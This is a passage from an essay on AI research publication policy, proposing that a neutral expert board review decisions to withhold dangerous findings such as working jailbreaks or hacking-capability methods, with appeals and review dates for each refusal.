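A better policy would list the kinds of information that need review before publication. These could include a universal jailbreak that still works, a training method that greatly improves an existing model's performance at hacking, or data that would restore knowledge a developer had filtered out. The policy should treat the idea, the code, the data and the weights separately, because they help different people. It should also not accept commercial value as a reason for secrecy. A company may keep trade secrets, but it shouldn't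 describe that secrecy as a safety measure. Under OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners, for example, partners had to submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds.

However, OpenAI also decided what counted as a safety reason. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model. A similar board, with specialists in the relevant danger and no financial interest in the result, could review decisions to withhold research. It would need strict security because it would see the most sensitive findings of several companies, and it would have to work quickly enough that researchers did not bypass it.

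Researchers should be able to appeal when the company refuses to let them publish, and outside scientists should be able to ask for access. Each refusal should have a review date, because a method that was dangerous and rare in January may be in three public papers by June. Staff who think a planned publication is too dangerous should also be able to appeal, and publication should wait until the board has answered.
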